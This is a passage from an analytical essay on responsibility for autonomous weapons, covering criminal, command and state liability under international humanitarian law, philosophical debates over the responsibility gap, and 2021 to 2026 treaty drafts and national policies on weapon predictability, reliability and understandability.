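
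Breaking a rule of IHL is not always a crime. Only people, not weapons, can be guilty of a war crime, and the Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

The commander of the reliable anti-radar weapon probably committed no crime under Article 30 if she did not foresee the deaths at the clinic, because she did not mean to kill the patients or know that she would. A more careful officer might have foreseen the deaths, but Article 30 does not treat carelessness as intent.

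Additional Protocol I makes certain attacks war crimes when committed "wilfully". States disagree about whether that word covers recklessness, where a commander foresees a risk and takes it anyway, or even negligence. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac report the lawyer Marta Bo's argument that a broad reading would encourage users to take more precautions, while a narrow one would leave them more room to take risks.

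In the invented radar mission, a commander who knows of a 33% chance that her weapon will attack a civilian transmitter is aware of a serious risk, but not that the attack will happen in the ordinary course of events. A court that read Article 30 strictly would acquit her, but one that accepted recklessness might convict her. If she ordered 100 such missions, she should expect about 40 wrong attacks and could be practically certain of at least one, without knowing which mission would cause it. A court would have to decide whether to judge her knowledge mission by mission or across the campaign.

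Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac think users are unlikely to program an autonomous weapon to attack civilians, and expect unlawful harm to come more often from a failure to take precautions. IHL treaties do not clearly make that failure a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, it can form part of the crime of intentionally attacking civilians, but a state that has not adopted that crime into its own law may have no basis for a prosecution.

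Opacity gives little protection to a commander who foresaw the effects. If she knew that her weapon attacked every bus it detected and sent it over a bus station, her ignorance of the software would be irrelevant. If the effects she foresaw were lawful, opacity does not make her use of the weapon a crime, because people are not criminally liable under Article 30 for using something they do not understand. Opacity can still make a prosecution harder, since a guilty commander could blame a technical failure that the prosecutor might be unable to disprove.

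Prosecutors could also consider charging the developers, who might have known about a fault that the commander was unaware of. The Rome Statute covers people who assist a crime, including by supplying the means to commit it. But developers usually work long before the attack, often in peacetime, and proving that they meant to help someone commit a war crime would be very difficult.

### Command responsibility

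A commander who orders a crime is responsible for the order. Command responsibility covers superiors who fail to control their subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be responsible for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The prosecutor charged Martić with ordering the shelling and, in the alternative, with failing to prevent it or punish those who carried it out, according to the ICRC's *Rule 61 Decision*, an extract from an earlier stage of the proceedings.

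Command responsibility generally does not cover the cases that Article 30 misses, even though its "should have known" standard is lower than knowledge. It requires a crime by a subordinate, and a weapon is not a subordinate. Suppose a lieutenant launches a reliable weapon that kills civilians in a way neither he nor his colonel foresaw. If the lieutenant lacked the intent and knowledge for a war crime, he committed no crime for which the colonel could be responsible.

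Once the colonel has a report that the weapon attacks farm vehicles, she and the lieutenant can both foresee the result of another launch over farmland. If he knowingly sends it there again and she does nothing, she may be responsible for his crime. To be responsible, she must have known, or had reason to know, what he was doing and what would follow, but she doesn't need to know why the software confuses a tractor with a tank.

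The "should have known" standard is less clear about how much technical knowledge a commander needs before the first bad report arrives. If her headquarters already had test results describing the error, a court might expect her to have read them. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac want states to clarify how the standard applies when a subordinate uses an autonomous weapon unlawfully.

### State responsibility

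A state can be responsible even if no individual has committed a crime. It is responsible when acts or omissions attributable to it, which include those of its armed forces, breach one of its international obligations without a recognised excuse. The state must then stop the violation if it is continuing and make full reparation. Because an omission can be a breach, poor training, supervision or weapon reviews may be enough. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac cite the United States' view that a state is responsible for individuals' violations that result from inadequate supervision or training.

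A state's responsibility depends partly on what its agents could reasonably have foreseen, including what they failed to notice. A state whose weapon worked as specified and struck beside a clinic would presumably be responsible if its planners could have foreseen an unlawful strike but overlooked or ignored the risk. A state with test reports of a recurring error, like those the US Army had about the Patriot, would find it hard to argue that the next such error was unforeseeable. Some states and lawyers hold that a state is generally not responsible for "true accidents", which nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

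A state might also plead force majeure, an excuse for unforeseen events beyond its control that make it materially impossible to meet an obligation. It cannot do so if it assumed the risk of the event. If a state fields an autonomous weapon after its own reviewers have warned that they cannot predict its behaviour in cities, it has arguably assumed the risk of what the weapon does there.

If officials foresaw the unlawful effects, the state could not use the weapon's opacity as an excuse. Opacity might even add a second breach, because a state bound by Article 36 may violate its duty to review a weapon before use if it adopts one that its reviewers could not assess.

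Opacity could still help a state avoid responsibility in practice, because victims and other governments would struggle to show whether a strike was an accident or the result of bad design, training or orders. Some lawyers therefore propose strict liability, which would make a state responsible for harm from its autonomous weapons whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. Victims would not have to prove what officials knew, and states would have a reason to keep these weapons in places they can control.

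## What moral responsibility requires

Strict liability would make a state pay for a death that nobody could have foreseen, but it would not make anyone blameworthy. Philosophers who write about autonomous weapons mostly care about blame. They ask whether, after a wrongful killing, there is a person whom the victim's family could fairly resent and who owes them an answer. Someone can be responsible in this sense without breaking any law.

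### Control and knowledge

In a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, the two main excuses for an action are that the person could not help it or did not know what they were doing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who injects poison from a mislabelled bottle lacks knowledge. Neither excuse works for people who caused their own lack of control or knowledge, such as a driver whose brakes fail after three skipped services.

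Reliability matters mainly for control. A commander controls whether her weapon takes off, but if it does not keep to the boundary or the timer she has set, she does not control where it goes or when it stops. Predictability of effects matters for knowledge, and technical predictability matters indirectly because she relies on test figures. Understandability can help her foresee the effects, but she can also foresee them in other ways.

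Operational predictability bears on both, because if she cannot anticipate the weapon's route, she neither knows nor controls it.

Moral responsibility also depends on what a person controlled and knew about. The commander whose weapon struck beside a clinic controlled the launch and knew about it, but did not control or know about the particular strike. Much of the philosophical dispute is about which of these facts matter for responsibility.

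### Machines that learn on the job

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) begins with ordinary machines. We hold the operator responsible for what happens if a machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer responsible if it does not. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame. The manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual, even an unwritten one, which describes what the device will do.

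Matthias thinks that learning machines break this arrangement. In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower keep adjusting to the building's traffic, and one day they leave an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the software will eventually reach the best possible average waiting time, but it could not have predicted this incident, because the lifts had changed their own settings since installation. Even a better programmer could not remove all such errors, because the software learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine's behaviour to be fairly held responsible for it, and calls this a responsibility gap.

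The premise concerns operational predictability, since nobody could anticipate an individual action. The lifts' technical predictability could still be excellent. Matthias argues in a footnote that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this does not guarantee that a machine will make no errors, and so does not settle who is responsible.

He also argues that people cannot read what a neural network has stored and can only infer it from tests. This opacity is secondary to his argument, because a network with frozen settings is just as opaque, but its test results stay valid as long as conditions stay the same. The argument is therefore much weaker for a weapon whose software stops changing before launch.

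Even for learning machines, Matthias moves too quickly from a lack of responsibility for one passenger's wait to a lack of responsibility for the risk of such waits. The lift manufacturer knew that its product would sometimes leave people waiting, and he accepts in another footnote that it might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. This leaves a responsibility gap for the executive's lost half-hour, but not for the decision to install lifts that will occasionally make someone wait like this.

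He also assumes that society needs learning machines and must therefore accept the gap. This is plausible for medical diagnosis in places without doctors, but less so for weapons, since many states have given up anti-personnel mines. An officer who used an unpredictable weapon when she could have used another, or none, is responsible for that choice.

### A machine that chooses

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) gives the argument its best-known military form. (A different Sparrow co-wrote the Institute for Defense Analyses paper on testing.) He imagines an aircraft, directed by sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine does this for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because it has malfunctioned or mistaken the soldiers for anyone else. If a human pilot had done this, we would charge him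 with a war crime.

Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be to blame. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes on the responsibility. The more autonomous the machine, the more it can make choices that the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. The commander did not control those choices either. Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be responsible, because we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and only something that can suffer can be punished.

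He thinks a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths. Otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and why the killing was done. Accidents will happen, but a weapon that typically leaves nobody to blame is unethical. An army that uses one must wrong either the victims, by holding nobody responsible, or the officer, by blaming her for something she did not control.

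Sparrow denies that unpredictability alone would free a commander from responsibility. If autonomy meant only that people cannot always predict a weapon's actions, then using the weapon would be like firing long-range artillery, where shells sometimes land on the wrong people and the officer who gave the order remains responsible. In his view, the commander escapes blame only if the machine really chooses its own targets, so that her orders influence what it does without determining it.

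Sparrow compares such machines with child soldiers. Sending a child assassin may be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height. But the adult who sends the child does not control him, and the child is too young to bear responsibility. Sparrow's argument against blaming the commander therefore does not depend on low reliability or low predictability of any kind. Only his argument for excusing the programmers depends on unpredictability, and like Matthias, he means the unpredictability of individual actions.

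This limits what the argument covers. Sparrow writes that existing weapons remain comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. An anti-radar weapon that matches a signal against a stored signature selects a target without choosing it in his sense, and so does a trained image recogniser. His remarks on mines fit awkwardly with this. He thinks mines also leave nobody taking responsibility for who dies, but a mine does not choose anything. Its effects are unpredictable, and by his own reasoning about artillery, the soldier who buried it should be responsible for them.

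### Denying or narrowing the gap

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, separates worries about how states might misuse autonomous weapons from objections that using them is wrong in principle, and gives the responsibility gap as an example of the latter. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects the claim that using them is wrong in principle and objects that Sparrow's argument has an incoherent presupposition.

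It is odd to treat a machine as enough of an agent to take a decision away from a commander, but not enough of one to answer for that decision. If it is not an agent, it is a complicated tool, and we blame people for what they do with tools. Sparrow would point to child soldiers, who seem to fall between the two. But when a child soldier shoots a villager, most of us would probably blame the adult who armed him more than if that adult had sent a grown man.

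Johannes Himmelreich, another philosopher, thinks the gap argument wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. He defines control by what would have happened if the commander had acted differently. If she had kept the weapon on the ground, it would have harmed nobody. He takes this as a step towards the more general view that superiors can be responsible because they are in command.

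This reply is good when harm is likely but weaker when the risk is small. If a launch carries a 1% chance of a wrong attack, the commander can ensure that none happens by not launching, but she cannot ensure that one happens by launching. Her power to prevent harm is enough to give her a duty of care. It is less obvious that it makes her responsible for a particular death, since she had no control over who would die.

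Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, argues for prohibiting weapons that operate without human supervision, but thinks some supervised weapons may be morally acceptable under restrictive conditions. A supervisor who can cancel a strike controls that strike as well as the launch, but she also needs to know when the machine is likely to be wrong, which the Patriot crews of 2003 did not.

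### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats often call for "meaningful human control" over weapons, meaning that people should stay in control of decisions to use force, and so morally responsible for them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes what this would require. It builds on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza that a person controls an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone acting out of a phobia fails the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. The paper extends both conditions from a single mind to people and machines acting together.

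Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander would not attack with children present, the system should detect children when they are there, and only then, and act accordingly. This has to hold across many situations that might have arisen, not only the one that did. One of their examples, software that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow, fails this condition in the same way as the recogniser that relied on mud.

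Tracking is a condition on how the machine behaves. It requires something like technical predictability over a wide range of conditions, and a target profile that fits what people care about. It does not require anyone to understand the machine, so an opaque recogniser could satisfy it. However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the machine's responsiveness to those concerns to be verifiable, so somebody needs evidence of it. Tests can provide some, and knowing the mechanism would help testers decide what else to try.

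Their second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who helps to design or use the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably blame her for those effects. She has to know the system's capabilities and limits, but she doesn't need to know how its software works.

The term "tracing" comes from how we treat drunk drivers. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when he hits someone, but we trace his responsibility back to when he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive. Likewise, a commander may have no control over a weapon when it strikes but still be responsible because of what she knew at launch.

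One person should meet both parts of this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a real gap in a case where the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders agree but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this case has both the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Training the commanders might close the gap, but better software would not, because the gap would exist even if the weapon were predictable to its programmers.

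Commanders could need a lot of training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon. She would need to know its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law where it will be used, how closely someone should supervise it, whether her staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well its operators were trained. They doubt that commanders will manage all this just because official procedures require it. They also think designers have a duty to build systems that users can check beforehand, as pilots check an aircraft before take-off.

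The phrase "in a position to understand" covers even an officer who had the test report on her desk and never opened it. That is right for assigning blame, because laziness should not be an excuse. But this standard does not protect the people the weapon could harm, who are safer only if she has read the report.

An attack can meet both conditions and still be unacceptable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who gains an advantage by using a weapon that she knows cannot comply with the law. The weapon tracks her reasons, even though they are bad, and she understands what it will do, so the weapon is fully under human control and she is fully to blame for using it.

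### Accepting responsibility in advance

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard assume that nobody can foresee everything an autonomous weapon might do. According to *A Moral Bind?* (2023), they would therefore allow such weapons only if a human accepts responsibility in advance for actions that nobody could have predicted or intended. They call this a "moral gambit". The person must take it willingly and with full knowledge of the risk, so an army could not assign it automatically by rank.

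Taddeo and Blanchard think the gamble can be permissible for non-lethal autonomous weapons but never for lethal ones, because those put other people's lives at stake. Using a weapon that may attack people nobody meant it to attack fails to respect civilians' immunity. Taddeo and Blanchard argue that even enemy soldiers, who are legitimate targets, are entitled to expect that anyone who kills them will do so on purpose, not because a gamble went wrong.

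The proposal would stop a commander from pleading surprise if she launched a weapon knowing that its effects were uncertain. It is less clear what her acceptance of responsibility adds. An officer who accepted responsibility for next week's weather would not be to blame for a flood, and a commander who knowingly sends a dangerous weapon over a town is to blame even if she refuses to accept responsibility. Acceptance can settle who will have to answer questions and pay compensation, but blame still depends on what the commander knew and could have done.

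The ban on gambling with lives would also cover much of ordinary warfare, since gunners know that some shells will miss their targets. Taddeo and Blanchard could answer that gunners know roughly how many will miss, whereas the user of an unpredictable weapon does not know the odds. That is a fair answer, but it applies to any weapon whose risks nobody has measured, autonomous or not, and it does not rule out a lethal autonomous weapon whose risks have been measured well.

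Their classification causes another difficulty because it depends on a weapon's purpose. A weapon used only to destroy equipment counts as non-lethal, so the commander who attacked the radar would have been allowed to take the gamble, even though it killed patients in a clinic. Taddeo and Blanchard would probably object that she had not met their other requirement, to reduce the risk of deaths as far as possible. But if that rules her mission out, the size of the risk matters more than whether the weapon counts as lethal.

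### Does anyone need an explanation?

Many organizations have argued that weapons should not contain AI that nobody can explain. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, cautiously criticizes this view. He argues that many autonomous military systems contain no AI, and that most of the rest contain AI that is fairly easy to explain. Where the software is opaque, he thinks explanations mainly help the people who design and debug it, and matter far less to its users. For users, he considers it more important that people and machines work well together, and he warns that an explanation may make users underestimate how likely mistakes are.

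The experiments with apartment prices give this warning some support, since participants who could see the model's formula were worse at correcting its large errors. Wood objects only to expecting too much of explainable AI.

His division of labour works best while conditions stay the same. When they change, the crew's experience may no longer apply, and the designers who could explain why may be thousands of kilometres away. The designers' findings also matter morally after a wrongful death, because they help to show who, if anyone, was at fault.

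### A fishing boat, a ferry and a sergeant

Suppose a navy sets a reliable weapon to attack the radar signature of enemy patrol boats in closed military waters. The commander first sends an aircraft to search the area, and it finds no civilians. Unknown to the navy, a fisherman has fitted his boat with a radar from a scrapped patrol boat, and he strays into the area after the search. The weapon works as designed and kills him. The commander caused his death, but she does not seem to have done anything wrong. If she had read reports that fishermen were buying these radars, she would be to blame for the same death, because she could have foreseen it.

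A soldier who buries a mine, by contrast, does not know who will step on it, but he knows that somebody may, so his ignorance of the victim's identity does not excuse him.

Suppose a weapon's image recogniser has fixed settings, but nobody can say how it tells warships from other vessels. In 3,000 trials in one strait, it has never picked out a ferry as a target, so by the 3/n rule the error rate there is probably below one in 1,000. A commander uses the weapon in the same strait under the same conditions, and it sinks a ferry. She is responsible for running a small, measured risk. Whether she should have run it depends on what she hoped to achieve and what alternatives she had. An explanation of the recogniser's settings would hardly change that judgement. But if she knew that the ferry company had just repainted its ships, she also knew that the test record might no longer apply.

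Understanding a weapon can even make its user more blameworthy. Suppose an officer designed an anti-radar seeker and knows exactly why it cannot tell civilian radars from military ones on a certain frequency. She also knows that three in ten transmitters in the area are civilian. She launches anyway, because a safer attack would take another day. She cannot predict which transmitter the weapon will hit, but that does not excuse her at all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin afterwards. The officer's decision is just as reckless if the weapon happens to hit a military radar.

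In the last case, a lieutenant sends a sergeant to search a house. She cannot inspect his reasoning any more than she could inspect a neural network's. Matthias observes that we use examinations and psychological tests because we cannot see what other people know and intend. Yet we still hold officers responsible for the orders they give, so opacity alone does not create a responsibility gap.

The comparison only partly helps defenders of opaque weapons. If the sergeant shoots a prisoner, he is responsible, and the lieutenant answers only for her own part. If a machine shoots the prisoner, the share of responsibility the sergeant would have had either goes to other people or disappears.

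The lieutenant also has grounds for trusting the sergeant that she would not have for trusting a machine with the same record. If she tells him not to shoot children, she can expect him to recognise a child wrapped in a blanket or wearing a soldier's helmet, even if his training never covered either. She knows this from a lifetime among people. A recogniser that had done equally well in trials might fail on the helmet, and experience with humans would not have warned her. (Humans fail in ways that machines do not, of course. The sergeant may shoot out of fear or revenge.)

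### The launch and the death

Imagine that 100 commanders each launch one weapon, and each weapon has an independent 1% chance of killing a civilian. The chance that at least one weapon kills a civilian is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Suppose exactly one does, and none of the commanders could foresee that it would be hers.

All 100 made the same choice with the same information. If the risk was justified, because the missions were important and nobody had a safer way to carry them out, then none of them acted wrongly, including the one whose weapon killed someone. She may feel terrible, and she owes the family the truth, but she is no more to blame than the other 99. If the risk was not justified, all 100 acted wrongly, and she must also answer for a death. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes her more blameworthy than the others or only less lucky.

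This removes much of the disagreement over the responsibility gap. Matthias is right that nobody foresaw the particular death, and Himmelreich is right that the commander controlled whether anyone ran the risk. Some deaths will still result from justified risks without anyone being to blame, as has always happened with artillery.

Sparrow could reply that a weapon might cause unforeseeable deaths so often that they become typical of it. But deaths that happen often become foreseeable, and an officer who has the reports of them and launches anyway is responsible for taking a known risk. Even if the software keeps changing, so that each mistake is new, she can know that it makes new mistakes. Officers can know these risks only if someone investigates the strikes and passes the results on to them. An army that does not investigate will go on calling each death an accident, and whoever decided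 against investigating is to blame for that.

The relatives may still not get the full answer Sparrow thinks they are owed. They can learn who launched the weapon, what she knew and what she hoped to achieve. If it was an artillery shell, an investigator may also be able to tell them that the wind carried it into their street, but if it relied on an opaque recogniser, there may be nobody who can explain why it attacked their father's van and not the one in front.

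## What draft treaty rules and national policies ask for

In May 2021, the ICRC urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Officials from 96 countries attended the UN General Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2025, and many of them called for a treaty. Most wanted a strict ban on unpredictable weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

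The ICRC's phrase combines three properties, so a lawyer applying it would have to decide whether the ban covers a weapon that lacks any one of them or only a weapon that lacks all three.

### One failure or three

Read strictly, the 2021 wording bans a weapon that fails the test for even one of the three properties.

The ICRC repeated its call for a ban in a submission to the UN Secretary-General in March 2024, and kept the word "and" in its position paper of October 2025. The summary it added in March 2026 uses "or" instead. In ordinary English, someone who cannot read, write or swim can do none of the three. On that reading, the ban would cover only weapons that fail all three tests. The ICRC almost certainly did not mean to narrow its proposal, and may have intended each verb as a separate ground for a ban. Treaty drafters could remove the doubt by writing "any of the following".

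A soldier understands his mine and can explain afterwards why it exploded, but he cannot predict who will step on it. The users of the image recogniser that passed 3,000 trials in one strait can predict its effects there quite well, but cannot explain them. A ban on weapons that fail any test would cover both weapons, and would prohibit the recogniser even in the waters where its users have good grounds to trust it. A ban on only those weapons that fail every test would cover neither. It would be odd for such a ban to leave out mines, because the ICRC's case for new rules draws on what mines did to civilians.

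The 2021 call referred only to a weapon's effects, while the 2026 summary also covers how the weapon functions. The drone swarm sent against a lone warship might therefore pass the 2021 prediction test but fail the 2026 one, because the navy cannot foresee which drone will attack first.

The scope of the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons depends on what "sufficiently predicted" means. The ICRC says that the user of any autonomous weapon cannot know exactly what it will strike, when or where. If that made a weapon unpredictable, the ban would cover every autonomous weapon, leaving none for the ICRC's proposed restrictions to apply to. "Sufficiently predicted" must therefore require less than exact knowledge. The most natural meaning is that the user can foresee the range of strikes the weapon might make and judge whether all of them would be lawful, which the ICRC already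 considers a duty under existing law.

### The clause on reliable and predictable weapons

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the Geneva expert group's draft of December 2025, would prohibit the use of a weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. This would require the weapon's effects to be predictable, although the draft does not use the words "predictable" or "reliable". Because the requirement depends on the circumstances, a weapon that is lawful at sea could be unlawful in a port.

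The draft's provisions on understanding are weaker. States "should" use testing, guidance and training to make sure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, and should provide "understandable" interfaces. No provision requires anyone to be able to explain a particular strike. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the expert group in March that the section on reviews, testing and training should become the basis for legal rules.

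At an online consultation in January 2026, participants pointed out that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, according to Acheson (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. One delegation wanted a ban on unpredictable systems.

By the group's last session, which began on 31 August, the chair had restored the words in a clause numbered 40C. Delegates argued over the clause in two debates, for which the UN provides automatic transcripts that are not official records. In the earlier debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the clause referred to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft in which he renumbered the clause 39C, dropped "explainable", put "adequately" back before "reliable", and left "predictable" and "traceable"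 unqualified. The report the group adopted the following night contained none of the four terms.

### Who wanted the words and who did not

Turkey made the most precise objection. Its delegate said that absolute predictability was not a realistic technical standard for learning systems, and that nobody could guarantee it for any complex system, "human operator or otherwise", according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. She asked for a qualifier such as "adequately", "reasonably" or "sufficiently". Australia, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom had made similar requests in the earlier debate, and Singapore and Japan credited France with proposing a qualifier.

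The clause's supporters were willing to accept a qualifier, which would have resolved this objection. Pakistan's delegate agreed that absolute predictability was impossible and said he was open to any qualifier. But he argued that people can anticipate a weapon's effects only if its behaviour is predictable, and he also linked traceability to accountability. Belgium and Austria offered to work on the language too.

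The United States delegate objected to the clause's terminology and preferred to delete the clause, although he was willing to keep working on it. He also wanted the surrounding paragraphs to state that their purpose was compliance with IHL. Israel supported deletion and singled out "traceable". It said the terms set no precise standard and their relationship to IHL was unclear.

Israel was right that the words are imprecise. "Predictable", for example, can refer to test results, individual actions or effects. But IHL also relies on vague words such as "excessive" and "feasible", and armies apply those every day. The objection that the terms have no link to IHL is weaker. Switzerland asked how anyone could comply with the law, for instance by assessing collateral damage, without predicting a weapon's effects. That is a good argument for predictability of effects, but a much weaker one for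 traceability, which helps investigators after an attack.

Mexico, Peru, Spain, Panama and Ukraine also defended the clause. Ukraine's delegate called the wording "ordinary common sense", because any responsible commander would want a weapon to be reliable and predictable. Ukraine took this position even though drones are central to the war it is fighting and it has as much reason as any state to avoid rules that would slow it down. Chile regretted that "explainable" had been removed, and Peru wanted it restored if other states insisted on removing other terms.

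The University of Nottingham's representative suggested adding definitions of reliability, as the probability that a weapon functions correctly and has its anticipated effects, and of predictability, as the anticipation of its outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions. Definitions would have helped, but these ones would have put a weapon's effects under reliability instead of predictability. A mine would count as predictable by these definitions, because its output is an explosion whenever someone steps on it.

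Utrecht University's representative, who also spoke for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, thought the group should address the substance of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability throughout the text instead of listing the four words. In the representative's view, the text already covered predictability by banning weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate, reliability through its provisions on testing and biased data, and explainability by requiring that people understand a weapon's capabilities. Traceability was largely missing, so the representative proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, to let them review how a weapon had functioned.

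This was a practical way around the dispute, but under one of the substitutions, a state could train its operators to understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations fully and still have nobody who could explain why the weapon attacked one van and not another.

According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report still contains restrictions on systems that cannot comply with IHL and affirms that compliance requires human control and judgement. A weapon whose effects nobody could foresee would probably fall under those restrictions anyway. The loss is greater for reliability and traceability, which mostly have to be inferred from existing law.

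Turkey joined the consensus but said, according to a United Nations transcript of the final day, that the text creates no new legal obligations and that every "must" in it reflects duties a state already has. It added that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. Without access to either, outsiders would struggle to check a government's claim that its engineers understand a weapon.

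### What the Review Conference decided

Before the Review Conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules. States at the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments.

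By September, 76 states had supported negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, which is a majority of its members, but the convention makes decisions by consensus. Press accounts of the new mandate mention no decision on whether a weapon must be predictable, reliable or understandable. The expert group can therefore reconsider the four deleted words, but the same governments can block them again.

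### American, NATO and British policy

Governments that resist a treaty have written some of these properties into their own policies. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, reissued in January 2023, requires testing to show that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". This requirement for technical predictability is hard to meet because testers have to imagine what an adaptive enemy will do.

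A weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. It must be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended attacks, which is a reliability requirement. The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. A weapon could meet that requirement even if its engineers could not explain how its neural network recognises a tank, provided the operator could tell what the weapon was doing.

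The directive also applies the department's 2020 AI principles, one of which is that AI should be "traceable". The United States opposed a clause in Geneva that included the same word, but the two positions are not necessarily inconsistent. The department can interpret its own principles, and its deputy secretary can waive the directive's senior-level review in cases of urgent military need, whereas other states could cite a treaty against the United States.

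Private suppliers can also impose conditions. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the department use its AI model for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling frontier AI systems "simply not reliable enough" for this. The government then designated the company a supply chain risk. Its rival OpenAI reached an agreement with the department that reportedly bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This condition adds no requirement for human control beyond those already in place. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and in Geneva that March the US delegation refused to accept the term "human control".

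NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. The reliability principle requires AI systems to have well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout their lives. The explainability and traceability principle requires AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". None of the six is named for predictability, but the governability principle requires people to be able to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off.

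The British Ministry of Defence published five principles in 2022, including reliability and understanding, and turned them into instructions for its staff in JSP 936 in 2024. JSP 936 requires the "relevant individuals" to appropriately understand a system and its outputs. Like Holland Michel's definition, this makes understanding depend on the person. In Geneva, Britain likewise asked for systems to be explainable to those who make decisions about developing and using them. It considered traceability so closely related to explainability that the text didn't need to include the term "traceability".

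The NATO and British principles apply to AI, not to autonomous weapons as such. They would cover a drone that uses machine learning to recognise targets but waits for a human's approval. They might not cover a simple mine or an anti-radar weapon that follows pre-programmed rules, even if it is hard to predict what it will strike.

### The texts side by side

| Text | Reliability | Predictability | Understandability | Limits on use |
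|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC summary, March 2026 | Not in the proposed ban | Functioning and effects "sufficiently" predicted | Functioning and effects "sufficiently" understood or explained | Targets, duration, scale, area and situations |
| Expert group's draft, December 2025 | Not named, but testing expected | Effects anticipated and limited | Capabilities and limitations understood | Targets, duration, area and number of attacks |
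| Expert group's draft, 3 September 2026 | "Adequately" reliable | Predictable, with no qualifier | Capabilities understood, "explainable" removed | A separate list of control measures |
| Expert group's adopted report, September 2026 | Reference removed | Reference removed | Reference to explainability removed | Human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply with IHL |
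| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Robust enough to minimise failures | Functions as anticipated in realistic conditions | Interface that trained operators understand | Time and area that match the commander's intentions |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Tested within defined uses | Not named | "Appropriately understandable" | Ability to switch the system off |
| British principles, 2022 | "Demonstrably reliable" | Not named | Understood by relevant individuals | None among the principle names |

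The treaty proposals focus on foreseeing effects, while the national and NATO policies focus on testing and on what the people in charge understand. This fits who wrote them, since a defence ministry can order its own engineers to run tests and train operators, but has less reason to promise other governments that it will foresee everything a weapon might hit.

### How predictable is predictable enough?

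Almost every text in the table uses a word such as "sufficiently", "adequately" or "appropriately", and none gives a figure. Holland Michel points out that there is no standard way to measure how predictable or understandable a military AI system is, and no universal threshold for either. The rules on mines set maximum failure rates because an engineer can count the mines that fail to destroy themselves, but it is much harder to count what a commander failed to foresee.

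Negotiators could measure predictability with the squared-error score used for forecasts, in which a lower score means a more predictable system. If a weapon strikes a civilian object at random on a share p of its missions, the lowest possible average score is p(1 − p), which is 0.0196 both at p = 2% and at p = 98%. A treaty that capped the score at 0.02 would permit both weapons, although one of them strikes a civilian object on nearly every mission, so the treaty would also need a limit on harm.

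The treaty would also have to specify who must predict the weapon's behavior and under what conditions of use. Otherwise, a state could test its weapon in an empty desert, report that its own engineers predicted its behavior very accurately, and then use the weapon in a city.

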